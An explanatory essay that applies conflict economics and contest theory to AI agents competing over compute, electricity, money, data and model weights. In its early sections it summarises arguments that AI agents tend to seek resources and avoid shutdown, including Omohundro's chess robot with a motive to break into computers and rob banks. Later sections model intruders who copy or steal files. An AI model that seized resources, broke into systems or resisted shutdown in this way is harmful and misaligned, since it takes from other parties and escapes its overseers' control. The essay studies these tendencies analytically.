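# Compute, energy and information as prizes in conflict between AI agents

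## The model of producing versus taking and the prize it assumes

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with some independence from the person who set them. Agents need hardware, electricity, files to work with and often money. Two agents that serve different owners may want the same chips or the same file, and one may try to take what the other has. Economists study situations like this in the economics of conflict, which looks at parties that can either make things or take them when nobody reliably enforces who owns what. They developed the theory mostly with people, tribes and states in mind, and prizes such as land or public office.

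How well the theory applies to AI agents depends a good deal on what they want. Suppose one agent breaks into a data centre and runs its own job on another agent's chips for a night. The victim permanently loses that night of computing. If the intruder instead copies a data file, the victim still has the complete file and can carry on with its work. The file may be worth less once a competitor also has it, but how much less, if at all, depends on more than the copying itself.

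### What sort of thing a prize is

A *prize* is anything that two or more agents would each like to have and may spend effort to get. A prize is *rival* if one agent's use of it leaves less for the others, as with an hour on a chip. It is *copyable* if an agent can use it without leaving less for others, as with a file (economists call this nonrival). Either kind is *excludable* if somebody can keep others away from it with a lock, a secret or a rule.

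Rivalry and excludability are separate properties. Published code is copyable and open to all, so nobody has to fight for it. A secret file is just as copyable, but an agent that wants it has to get past whatever guards it. Fish in a shared lake are rival, but it is hard to keep others from catching them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources of that kind, including a fishing lake. Even the most advanced of those models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

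Two more properties matter in a fight: whether an agent can seize the thing from a distance, and whether it can destroy it. Software agents act mostly through networks, so the first property strongly affects what they can take. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. Tables are rival goods, and the assistant takes them all remotely. The second property matters because an agent that cannot win a prize may still be able to deny it to someone else, or threaten to.

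The table sorts seven prizes by these properties. Compute here means processing capacity, measured in chip-hours or operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a file, which anyone who has it can copy and, with enough hardware, run.

| Prize | Rival or copyable | Excludable | Seizable from a distance | Destroyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rival | Yes, through accounts and job schedulers | Yes, by running a job on someone else's machine | An attacker can waste the hours |
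| Electricity | Rival | Yes, at the switch or the meter | Only through the controls, or through the machines that draw it | An attacker can cut the supply |
| Chips | Rival | Yes, behind a locked door | Their use, yes; the objects, no | Yes |
| Money (account balances) | Rival | Yes, by password or key | Yes, by a transfer | Seldom, though a lost key can strand a balance |
| Data | Copyable | While it stays secret | Yes, by copying | Yes, if no other copy exists |
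| Code | Copyable | While it stays secret | Yes, by copying | Yes, if no other copy exists |
| Weights | Copyable | While they stay secret | Yes, though the files are large | Yes, if no other copy exists |

The money row is the most likely to surprise readers, because money can be digital without being copyable. A bank balance is as digital as a data file, but it is still rival because the ledger lets only one holder spend each unit. The last column matters especially for the bottom three rows. An agent can copy those prizes and leave the originals intact, but it may have reasons not to. If an intruder copies a file and then deletes the only original, the victim has lost it completely.

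### Why agents with different tasks want the same inputs

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gives the usual argument that programs with unrelated goals, such as playing chess and booking freight, will still want the same things. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted, and that one of these is to acquire resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to search for moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks, although neither is part of its goal.

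Omohundro treats information a little differently from other resources. An agent that gets to a resource first can stop others from using it, which is a reason to hurry. An agent can get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He also expects systems to keep redundant copies of their data in scattered places, a defence that isn't available for a chip.

Several authors have since tried to prove something like this. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a world of separate regions, where having more resources makes more actions possible. Extra resources never make the agent worse off, since it can leave them unused. If the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and can extract resources there that let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources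 from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the loss there. Such an agent trades with others only while trade brings in more than force would.

A different line of work starts from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. They show that, under most ways of reshuffling rewards over the states an agent might end up in, a state with more options is at least as powerful as one with fewer. Optimal policies therefore tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which leaves the agent in a single state forever. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites work extending these results to some sub-optimal policies and to agents that learn their goals.

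The theorem's implications for real systems are less clear. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents accumulate resources at others' expense. As a counterexample to their reasoning, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The theorem then implies that most agents will prefer to go there. If a sensible agent wouldn't prefer those states just because there are more of them, counting options is not a good guide to what agents want. Thorstad also objects that agents don't necessarily pursue something because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

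*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the thesis. It defends power as a convergent goal in a formal sense, but also proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. The author expects the thesis to predict behaviour best where agents can get absolute or near-absolute power.

A theory of conflict needs only the weaker claim that more chips, money or data would be useful to the agents involved, which Thorstad grants in the bank example. Whether an agent takes them depends on what it would have to give up to do so and on what the other side does about it. The power-seeking theorems leave out the other side almost entirely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their own model can handle other agents only by assuming that its agent already knows how to predict them.

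### Producing or taking

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys *production-appropriation models*, in which agents split their resources between producing output and taking or defending it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the first such model to Trygve Haavelmo in 1954, and remark that this part of his work had no discernible impact. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took the question up again decades later. Further versions followed, including ones by Skaperdas and by Grossman and Kim.

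The literature calls the second use "guns" or arms. For an AI agent, arms might be computing time used to probe another system's defences or harden its own. The models also assume that no higher authority governs the parties. That is a strong assumption for software, since an operator can usually revoke an agent's access. It fits best where the agents have different owners or the operator has lost track of them.

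To turn arms into results, the models use a *contest success function*, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from the effort both sides put in. The workhorse is the ratio form. With arms g₁ and g₂, agent 1 gets

p₁ = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)

and agent 2 gets the rest. The exponent m measures how decisive arms are. At m = 1 the formula is simply agent 1's fraction of all the arms, so an agent with twice its opponent's arms gets two thirds.

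Now the simplest case. Each of two agents has 1 unit of resource. It puts g into arms and 1 − g into production, and the two together produce 2 − g₁ − g₂, all of which is up for grabs. With m = 1, agent 1 receives

g₁/(g₁ + g₂) × (2 − g₁ − g₂) = 2g₁/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁.

The right-hand side follows from multiplying out. Agent 1 takes g₂ as given and chooses the g₁ that makes this largest, which means setting the derivative to zero:

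2g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² − 1 = 0.

The agents are identical, so we can look for a solution with g₁ = g₂ = g. The equation becomes 2g = 4g², which gives g = 1/2, so each agent puts half of what it has into arms. Total output is 1 instead of 2, and each agent receives 1/2 instead of the 1 it could have had if neither had armed.

Neither agent has to be foolish or spiteful for this to happen. Suppose each starts with arms of only 0.1, which leaves each with 0.9. The same equation gives agent 1's best reply, g₁ = √(2g₂) − g₂, which is about 0.35. Agent 1 then collects about 1.21, and agent 2's payoff falls to about 0.35. Agent 2's best reply to arms of 0.35 is about 0.49, and agent 1's best reply to that is very nearly 0.5. After these three moves, neither can gain much by changing its arms. Total disarmament is even less stable, because any amount of arms, however small, wins everything against an unarmed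 opponent.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's general formula, each agent puts m/(m + 1) of its resource into arms, so both agents end up poorer when weapons are more decisive (higher m). With m = 1/2, each puts a third of its resource into arms, and together they produce 4/3.

The model also gives odd results when the agents start with unequal resources. If one agent has 1.4 units and the other has 0.6, each still puts 1/2 into arms and ends up with 1/2. The poorer agent draws level with the richer one by spending five sixths of its resource on arms, a result Hirshleifer named the paradox of power. But the poorer agent is still worse off than if each had kept what it made, because it would then have had 0.6.

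The outcome changes if the agents differ in skill. If each agent again has 1 unit but agent 1 is four times as productive, agent 1 gives up a lot of output for every hour it spends on arms. It therefore arms less than agent 2, about 0.42 against 0.83, and wins only a third of the total. It ends with 0.83, where secure property would have given it 4. In this version the less productive agent gains from the lack of enforcement, getting 1.67 instead of 1.

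### A fixed prize

Often the agents fight over something that already exists: a block of reserved chip-hours, say, worth V to either of them. Each spends g, and agent 1 expects p₁V − g₁. With m = 1, the condition for a best choice is

V × g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1,

and with both sides equal this gives g = V/4. Half the value of the prize goes into the struggle for it. If the block is worth 100, each side spends 25; the winner clears 75, the loser is down 25, and on average each comes out 25 ahead.

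This answer matches the earlier one because, when m = 1, the payoff in the production model is 2g₁/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁, the same as in a contest for a fixed prize of 2. A quarter of that prize is 1/2.

Waste grows with the number of contestants. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a formula for n identical contestants. In this simple case, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, or half for two contestants, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. As n grows, each contestant spends less, but total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Hammond and colleagues observe that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a large n is plausible. The formula assumes that every contestant fights for itself, though, and copies under one owner might not. Corchón's general model also allows contestants to value the prize differently, which becomes important when the prize can be copied.

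A defender's advantage reduces the resources wasted on arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest success function, used by Grossman and Kim to separate offence from defence, that favours one side with a weight φ. When both sides have equal arms, the favoured side wins with probability φ. Solving the fixed-prize contest with m = 1 shows that each side puts φ(1 − φ)V into arms. This is the familiar V/4 at φ = 1/2, but it drops to 0.16V at φ = 0.8, because the attacker is unlikely to win and the defender needs few arms to hold the prize. Security measures that favour the defender therefore save resources for both sides, as long as the measures themselves take few resources.

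All of this depends on the ratio form, which Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought had a crucial flaw because it makes peace impossible. He proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, along an S-shaped curve. An unarmed agent then keeps some chance of winning the prize, or some share of it, even against an armed one. In his numerical example, with a prize of 100 and a fairly flat curve, the first unit of arms brings an expected gain of exactly one unit, which only offsets the unit put into arms. Neither side gains by starting a fight, so both stay unarmed with 50 each.

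Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an open field with full information, and the difference form to fit struggles with refuges, imperfect information and victors who get tired or distracted. Networks have plenty of hiding places, which seems to favour the difference form, though an attacker can also take over an entire machine through a single missed flaw. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function, so V/4 is better taken as a worked example than as a forecast.

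### Constant sum, negative sum

Once the agents have armed and produced, total output is fixed, so dividing it is a constant-sum game in which an extra unit for one agent is a unit less for the other. The common description of fights over resources as zero-sum fits this stage, but the whole game, from the moment the agents decide how to use their resources, has a negative sum compared with peace. Between them they could have had 2 units, but they have 1 because they put the rest into arms, which produce nothing. This loss occurs even if nobody ever attacks, since, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas stress, parties may arm only to bargain from strength or to deter.

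Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose goals partly diverge, that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off. By that definition, a lopsided division of a fixed stock of chip-hours is not conflict, however unfair, because one agent can gain only if the other loses. If two agents each spend a quarter of the stock's value contesting it and then split it evenly, they are in conflict, because both would prefer the same split without the spending.

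### Where the model assumes a rival prize

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the fixed-prize model, the winner claims the entire resource, "leaving nothing for her opponent". The model therefore assumes that the prize is rival, which is true of a block of chip-hours but not of a data file that an intruder has copied.

The assumption that the prize is rival is easy to miss in the algebra. The contest success function has p₂ = 1 − p₁, and Hirshleifer notes that p can mean either a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Both readings give each side the same expected payoff if the prize is rival and the agents are indifferent to risk, but the readings differ if the prize can be copied. Suppose an intruder tries to copy a file and the holder tries to keep the intruder out. The intruder either gets in or doesn't, so the two chances still add up to 1, but the shares need not, because after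 a successful break-in both agents can have the whole file. The formula for who wins the contest can stay the same, but the payoff, pV − g, has to change because it treats an agent that loses the contest as losing all of V.

Existing refinements do not make that change. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contests that can end in a draw, so the chances of winning add up to less than 1. Corchón allows the prize to grow with the contestants' efforts, but they still divide it. The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares makes the same assumption, since its agent must allot its resources to different regions without overlap. That is right for energy, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares also count technology as a resource, and a technique written down in a file could serve every region at once. To capture this, a modeller would have to add actions that produce more copies.

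In the production model, the contested output is also rival, because one agent cannot consume what the other has consumed. If the output were something like code or research results, each agent could have all of it, and the concern would instead be who would still produce it.

The term 1 − g contains a second assumption of rivalry, which holds up much better. An agent can use each unit of its own resource for arms or for production, but not both. If it spends an hour of computing on breaking into a server, it can't spend that hour on its task, whether it wants the server's processors or the files on its disk. So each unit of effort spent fighting over a file is as wasteful as one spent fighting over a chip.

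## How a contest changes when the prize can be copied

A model of a contest can cover files as well as chips if it includes two numbers. Let V be what a prize is worth to the agent that holds it. The *holder's loss*, d, is the fraction of V that the holder loses when another agent obtains the prize. The *taker's gain*, t, is what the other agent gets, also as a fraction of V. If an intruder steals a night of chip time, d = 1, and t = 1 too if the night is worth as much to the intruder as to the holder. If the intruder copies a file of weather records and the holder goes on using the original as before, d may be close to 0 while t is still 1.

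When one agent takes the prize from another, the taker gains tV and the holder loses dV, so their joint value changes by (t − d)V. The transfer is zero-sum only when t = d. It creates value when t is larger and destroys it when d is larger.

When a prize is copied, d and t depend on how much it is worth to each agent once both have it. For example, two agents might hold the same list of sales leads, each of whom will buy only once. If the agents split the orders evenly, the original holder drops from V to V/2 and the taker rises from 0 to V/2, so d = t = 1/2. Copying the list is then zero-sum, like stealing a chip-hour, but half as much value changes hands. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) studies contests of this kind, in which everyone who meets a criterion gets the same prize, but the prize may shrink as the number of winners grows. A fixed total V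 that k winners share as V/k is one example. More generally, the paper assumes that the total never falls as winners are added, and that each extra winner adds no more than the one before. For two equal holders, this puts the total after copying between V and 2V. If it is 1.5V, each agent has 0.75V, so d = 0.25 and t = 0.75.

Even that mild assumption fails for some secrets. A trading rule may work only while nobody else trades on it. Once two agents use it, prices move and both lose most of the profit, so d is close to 1 and t is small.

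### What each side spends

Suppose the taker spends x on getting the prize and the holder spends y on keeping it, both in the same units as V. The taker succeeds with probability p = x/(x + y), the ratio form with m = 1. The taker expects a net gain of p × tV − x, and the holder expects to be left with V − p × dV − y. The holder keeps (1 − d)V whatever happens, so it fights only to protect dV, while the taker fights to gain tV.

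Setting each side's derivative to zero, as before, gives

tV × y/(x + y)² = 1 for the taker,

dV × x/(x + y)² = 1 for the holder.

Both left-hand sides equal 1, so ty = dx, and the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting that back in gives

x = t²d/(t + d)² × V,

y = td²/(t + d)² × V,

p = t/(t + d).

Together they spend td/(t + d) × V.

Economists call this a contest with unequal valuations, and they normally apply it to a rival prize that one contestant wants more than the other. The same algebra works for a file because it depends only on what the taker stands to gain and what the holder stands to lose. The general formula in Corchón's survey reduces to the one above for two contestants with equal costs, and *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for any number of contestants. Cornes and Hartley proved in *Asymmetric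 Contests with General Technologies* (2001) that a contest of this linear kind has exactly one equilibrium, a set of efforts from which no contestant gains by changing only its own.

The total, td/(t + d) × V, is always less than the smaller of dV and tV. A fight therefore stays small if either side has little at stake, however much the other has. Unequal stakes also reduce waste relative to what is at stake. The total is at most half the average of dV and tV, and it reaches half only when d = t. Similarly, Cornes and Hartley found that contestants who differ in skill waste a smaller proportion of the prize than equally skilled contestants do.

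Contenders who value the prize less than their rivals do are discouraged from competing. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this effect to explain why few interest groups lobby over a given policy, and why they spend little compared with what the policy is worth. With only two contenders, neither drops out completely, but a third can. If two agents each value a block of chip-hours at 100, a third agent that values it at less than 50 does best to stay out.

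It is unclear whether AI agents would spend these amounts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and reports that nobody has published such a comparison for contests of this type. The nearest evidence comes from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), which tested language-model agents in two other games, one about sharing network resources and one about competing firms. When prompted to maximise their net utility over several rounds and told that the game was not zero-sum, the agents tended to maximise the group's total utility instead of playing the equilibrium. Such agents might fight less over a copyable file than the formulas imply, although a thief and its victim may not see themselves as players in a shared game.

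### Three prizes compared

The values of d and t in this table are illustrative, not estimates, and the other columns follow from the formulas. The joint result is the expected change in the two agents' combined value, after subtracting both agents' efforts, compared with leaving the prize where it was.

| Prize | d | t | Taker spends | Holder spends | Taker succeeds | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
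| Rival prize, such as a chip-hour | 1 | 1 | 0.25V | 0.25V | 50% | −0.50V |
| Nearly harmless copy | 0.2 | 1 | 0.139V | 0.028V | 83% | +0.50V |
| Secret that is valuable only while exclusive | 1 | 0.3 | 0.053V | 0.178V | 23% | −0.39V |

A contest over a chip-hour is the familiar one in which each side spends V/4. Nothing is created or destroyed when the chip-hour changes hands, so the joint loss is the 0.50V that the two sides spend.

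For the nearly harmless copy, t + d = 1.2 and (t + d)² = 1.44. The taker puts in 0.2/1.44 = 0.139V of effort and the holder puts in 0.04/1.44 = 0.028V. A successful copy adds 0.8V to the joint value and happens five times in six, so the expected addition is 0.667V. Subtracting the combined effort of 0.167V leaves 0.50V. On average, the taker ends up 0.69V ahead and the holder 0.19V worse off, mostly from the copying itself and partly from the effort of defending.

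The secret has the worst ratio of harm to benefit, with the holder losing about 26 units for every unit the taker gains. The taker's expected profit is about 0.016V, because most of its attempts fail and a successful one brings little. The holder loses 0.41V to theft and to guarding against it. The taker still has a reason to try, because its expected profit, t³/(t + d)² × V, is always positive.

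Putting the transfer and the spending together gives a general formula for the joint result:

t(t − 2d)/(t + d) × V.

This is positive only if t is more than twice d, because the taker's gain has to exceed the holder's loss by more than the resources used in the fight. With d = 0.2 and t = 0.3, a copy would add a little to the joint value, but the contest over it leaves the two agents together 0.06V worse off.

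If each of two agents holds a different file and tries to copy the other's, the same threshold determines whether both gain. When both files are nearly harmless to share, each agent gains 0.69V as a taker and loses 0.19V as a holder, for a net gain of 0.50V, but when both are secrets of the kind in the table, each has a net loss of 0.39V. Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, reached a similar conclusion about countries. They found that a spying country typically gains, even if its target runs counter-espionage, and that two producing countries that spy on each other may both be better off, because espionage transfers technology between them.

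Spending alone is a poor measure of the damage in such cases. Hurley (1998), in *Rent dissipation and efficiency in a contest with asymmetric valuations*, proposed measuring the share of the largest obtainable benefit that a contest captures, and showed that this measure and total spending can lead to opposite conclusions. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, add what the contestants spend to the value lost when the prize goes to the side that values it less.

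For a file, the second kind of loss takes a slightly different form, which depends on how much value copying destroys. For the nearly harmless copy, the best outcome is that both agents have it, which would add 0.80V with no effort spent. The contest falls 0.30V short of that, with 0.17V going into effort and 0.13V lost because one attempt in six fails. For the secret, the best outcome is that it is not copied. The contest falls 0.39V short of that, with 0.23V going into effort and 0.16V destroyed by successful thefts.

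### What happens as the holder's loss shrinks

A smaller d makes the holder defend less, but the taker's response depends on which side initially had more at stake. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) showed that if the underdog comes to value the prize more, both sides spend more. If the favourite comes to value it more, the favourite spends more and the underdog spends less.

In the nearly harmless case, the holder is the underdog. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the holder's spending from 0.028V to 0.082V and the taker's from 0.139V to 0.204V. In the case of the secret, the taker is the underdog. Lowering d from 1 to 0.3 increases the taker's effort from 0.053V to 0.075V, because the holder guards the secret less closely and an attack is more likely to succeed. The taker's effort starts to fall only when d drops below t. A secret that becomes somewhat less sensitive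 may therefore attract more attacks for a while.

As d approaches 0 with t fixed at 1, the conflict fades because the holder loses any reason to resist. Both efforts go to zero, the taker's chance of success goes to 1, and the joint result approaches the full tV. At d = 0.01, for example, the taker spends just under 0.01V and succeeds 99% of the time, while the holder spends about 0.0001V.

The formula does not apply at exactly d = 0, because the contest then has no equilibrium. The holder spends nothing, so any effort by the taker wins. The taker therefore wants to spend the smallest possible amount above zero, but no such amount exists. This hardly matters in practice, because finding, sending and storing a file takes some minimum effort, and a taker that meets no resistance spends only that. If d is negative, the holder benefits when others have a copy, so it can publish the file.

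### Locks, and who moves first

Locks that favour the defender save effort on both sides when the two value a rival prize equally. When the stakes differ, stronger locks can have the opposite effect. With φ again as the defender's chance of winning when efforts are equal, the taker succeeds with probability

p = (1 − φ)x / ((1 − φ)x + φy),

and solving the contest again shows that total spending is highest when φ = t/(t + d), the point where the lock exactly offsets the difference in stakes and makes the odds even. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues cite a related result by Baik, that a contestant's greater strength can make up for an opponent's greater motivation.

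For the nearly harmless copy, total spending peaks at φ = 0.83, so a lock with φ = 0.8 brings it almost to its maximum. The taker spends 0.247V, the holder spends 0.049V, and the attempt succeeds only 56% of the time. The joint result drops from +0.50V to +0.15V. The same lock on the secret reduces the taker's spending to 0.019V, the holder's to 0.065V, and the taker's chance of success to 7%. The joint loss shrinks from 0.39V to 0.13V. Good security is worth having for secrets, but for files that do little harm when they spread, it mostly makes copying take more effort. The holder may still want the lock, since the gains from copying go to the taker.

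The formulas so far assume that both sides choose their efforts at the same time, but the owner of a server usually sets up its defences before anyone attacks. Suppose φ is back at 1/2, the holder commits to y first and the taker can see it. The taker's best reply is then √(tV × y) − y, which falls to zero once y reaches tV. The holder of the secret can therefore stop the attack altogether by spending 0.3V, which is less than the 0.41V it would otherwise lose. A holder does best to stop the attack completely whenever d is at least twice t. The holder of the nearly harmless file would do better to spend only 0.01V and let the taker succeed nine times in ten.

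Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, focus on a possible equilibrium in which nobody puts resources into offence and property is completely secure. In the simple contest above, low t and high d favour this outcome. The holder of an exclusive secret would then keep it exclusive, but would still have to put resources into defence even if nobody ever attacked.

The damage an attack causes can help protect a rival prize, but it usually doesn't protect a file. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an attacker that damages a defender's territory by invading it. If the attacker wins, it inherits the damage, so fighting harder makes the prize less valuable to it. The attacker's force therefore lowers t. Even when effort costs both sides the same, the defender is more than twice as likely to win, and the paper suggests that any additional cost of taking part would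 effectively deter the attacker. An intruder that copies a file usually avoids this problem because it can leave with a perfect copy even if the break-in causes damage.

### Teams and crowds

Whether a prize can be copied also affects which groups put the most effort into winning it. A team of ten agents that wins 100 chip-hours has ten hours for each member, but if it wins a file, every member can have the whole file. Corchón describes a result of Esteban and Ray that covers both cases. In their model, the prize is worth V/nᵅ to each member of a winning group of n. At α = 0 every member gets the full value V, and at α = 1 the members divide it. Each member chooses its own effort, which reduces its payoff by an amount that grows as effort to the power β. The smaller group makes the greater total effort if and only if α + 1 is more than β.

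With β = 1.5, the smaller group fights harder for chip-hours and the larger group fights harder for the file. This result depends on self-interested members who would rather leave the work to others. It does not hold if one owner runs all ten agents and sets their efforts, because then none of them free-rides.

*A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) models a contest that several separate contestants can win at once. Economists use "rent-seeking" for spending to obtain a privilege such as a subsidy or a tariff, and they have long puzzled over why lobbyists spend so little compared with what they win. Leppälä's explanation is that many lobbyists want different things. A tariff for one industry doesn't rule out a subsidy for another, though a government will grant only a limited number of favours.

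In his model, n contestants each want a separate award worth R. A contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor for luck. It wins if its performance is better than a fraction a of the best performance among the others. At a = 1, only the top performer wins. At a = 1/2, anyone who does more than half as well as the best of the rest gets an award. With a suitable distribution of luck, and effort that has constant returns, contestant i wins with probability

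pᵢ = xᵢ / (xᵢ + a × the sum of the others' efforts).

These chances can add up to more than 1, as they should if several contestants can win. In equilibrium, each contestant spends

a(n − 1)R / (a(n − 1) + 1)²,

and the expected number of awards is n/(a(n − 1) + 1). For ten contestants the formulas give these results:

| Exclusivity a | Expected awards | Each spends | Total spending | Spending per award | Each contestant's expected profit |
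|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.09R | 0.9R | 0.9R | 0.01R |
| 1/9 | 5 | 0.25R | 2.5R | 0.5R | 0.25R |
| 1/81 | 9 | 0.09R | 0.9R | 0.1R | 0.81R |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R |

The last row is a limit, because a contestant still needs to make a token effort to win. Going from one award to five nearly triples total spending, although spending per award falls by almost half. When ten contestants compete for a single award, each has a poor chance of winning, so it isn't worth making much effort. With nine awards, a little effort is nearly always enough. Contestants try hardest when their chances are about even, which is why total spending peaks when half of them can expect to win. Leppälä points out that a policymaker who benefits from being lobbied would choose that number of awards.

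The contestants are better off despite the extra spending. Each one's expected profit rises from 0.01R to 0.25R because there are five times as many awards. Sharing raises total spending only if there are at least three contestants. With two, total spending is highest when there is a single award, so any sharing reduces it.

Total spending depends on how winners are picked as well as how many there are. Leppälä compares his contest with others that fix the number of awards in advance. For ten contestants and five awards, his formulas give total spending of about 3.2R if the contest picks winners one at a time and removes each from later rounds, or if it picks losers one at a time. Spending is only 0.5R if the contest eliminates losers by choosing the group of survivors at each stage. Total spending can therefore differ by a factor of more than six even when it is known that five of ten agents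 will get access.

This applies only partly to copying. Leppälä's contestants don't take anything from a holder, and one contestant's award doesn't reduce the value of another's. They compete only because each has to come close to the top performer, whereas an agent that copies an unguarded file doesn't have to match anyone's performance. Leppälä's contest resembles rationed access, as when a data provider admits every applicant whose bid is near the best one. Leppälä's examples include school admissions and bonuses for all sales staff who come within some fraction of the top seller.

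In a case closer to copying, five takers go after the same file, and the holder has one lock that works against all of them. Each taker that gets a copy gains V and the holder loses 0.2V, however many others succeed. The holder has 5 × 0.2V = V at stake, as much as if the file were a rival prize. In equilibrium, the holder and the five takers each spend 0.25V, and each taker succeeds half the time. Total spending is 1.5V, more than the file was originally worth to the holder. The expected 2.5 copies add 2V to the joint value, so the agents are 0.5V ahead overall, the same as with one taker. If the holder had given the file to all five, they would have been 4V ahead.

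## Producing ideas when others can copy them

The contests discussed so far are over files that already exist. An agent that expects others to copy its work may decide not to make anything new, or that it would gain more by copying.

*Inventors and Pirates* (Grossman, 2000), a working paper published in a journal in 2005, models people who are all potentially creative and choose to be either inventors or pirates, whichever pays more. Inventors split their time between creating ideas and guarding them. Pirates take the saleable value of other people's ideas in any way, from bootlegging books to imitating designs. Inventors guard their ideas with locks, encryption, patents and lawyers, and also by working on less valuable ideas because they are harder to copy.

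### How many turn pirate

Let Ω be the value of the ideas an inventor could create by working on them full time. If an inventor spends G hours guarding for each hour of creating, it has 1/(1 + G) of its time left for creating, and its ideas are worth Ω/(1 + G). There are R pirates per inventor. The last ingredient, θ, measures how easy piracy is, which depends on technology and law. Music compression raised θ, and better encryption lowers it. The inventor keeps a fraction

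p = 1/(1 + θR/G)

of the value of its ideas, and the pirates take the rest. This is the ratio form again, since p also equals G/(G + θR), with guarding on one side and pirates on the other.

The inventor's income is p × Ω/(1 + G). Substituting for p and multiplying out gives

Ω / (1 + G + θR + θR/G).

One inventor can't change the number of pirates, so it chooses G to make G + θR/G as small as possible. Setting the derivative, 1 − θR/G², to zero gives

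G = √(θR).

Inventors therefore guard more when piracy is easier or pirates are more numerous.

For each inventor, R pirates share the fraction 1 − p. Since (1 − p)/p = θR/G, each pirate earns θ/G times as much as an inventor. If G is below θ, piracy pays better and some inventors switch. If G is above θ, pirates switch to inventing. The two incomes are equal only when G = θ, and putting that into G = √(θR) gives R = θ as well. So in equilibrium

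R = G = θ and p = 1/(1 + θ).

Only 1/(1 + θ) of the population invents, and inventors spend only 1/(1 + θ) of their time creating, so output per head is Ω/(1 + θ)².

Suppose there are 300 agents, each able to create ideas worth 90, and θ = 0.5. A third of them, 100 agents, become pirates. The other 200 spend a third of their time on guarding, so each creates ideas worth 60. Each inventor keeps two thirds of that, or 40, and loses 20 to the pirates, who collect 200 × 20 = 4,000 in total, also 40 each. Output per head is 40 instead of 90, or 44% of the maximum. The pirates could have created 30 of the missing 50 per head, and the inventors could have created the other 20 in the time they spent guarding.

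### What if copying changes the total?

These results depend on the assumption in Grossman's model that piracy divides the saleable value of an idea between the inventor and the pirates without changing the total. That is true if, when more sellers push the price down, sales rise just enough to keep buyers' total spending the same. The pirates then gain what the inventor loses, as with the shared list of sales leads, so the contest over an existing idea is constant-sum even though anyone can copy it.

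It is simple to relax this. Let pirates gain k for every 1 that inventors lose. If k is above 1, copying adds value, perhaps because pirates reach buyers whom the inventor didn't serve. If k is below 1, competition destroys some of the value. An inventor's best choice of G is still √(θR), but a pirate now earns kθ/G times an inventor's income. Incomes are equal at G = kθ, which gives R = k²θ, p = 1/(1 + kθ) and an income of Ω/(1 + kθ)² for everyone. With θ = 0.5 the results are as follows:

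| Pirates' gain per unit lost, k | Pirates among all agents | Inventors' time spent guarding | Share that inventors keep | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 20% | 80% | 0.64Ω |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0.44Ω |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 0.25Ω |

Agents are worse off when copying adds more value. In a contest over an existing file, a bigger gain to the taker for the same loss to the holder raised their combined welfare. When agents must first produce the ideas, the bigger gain draws them away from inventing until copying yields no more than inventing does, and by then there is much less to copy. When copying destroys value, few agents copy and most keep inventing.

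The calculation changes if the added value goes to users instead of pirates. Grossman notes that piracy can lower prices so that more people use an idea, which raises its social value even if sellers earn no more in total. His model leaves out this benefit. If it is large, users may be better off with many pirates than the income figures suggest, at least until people stop producing new ideas.

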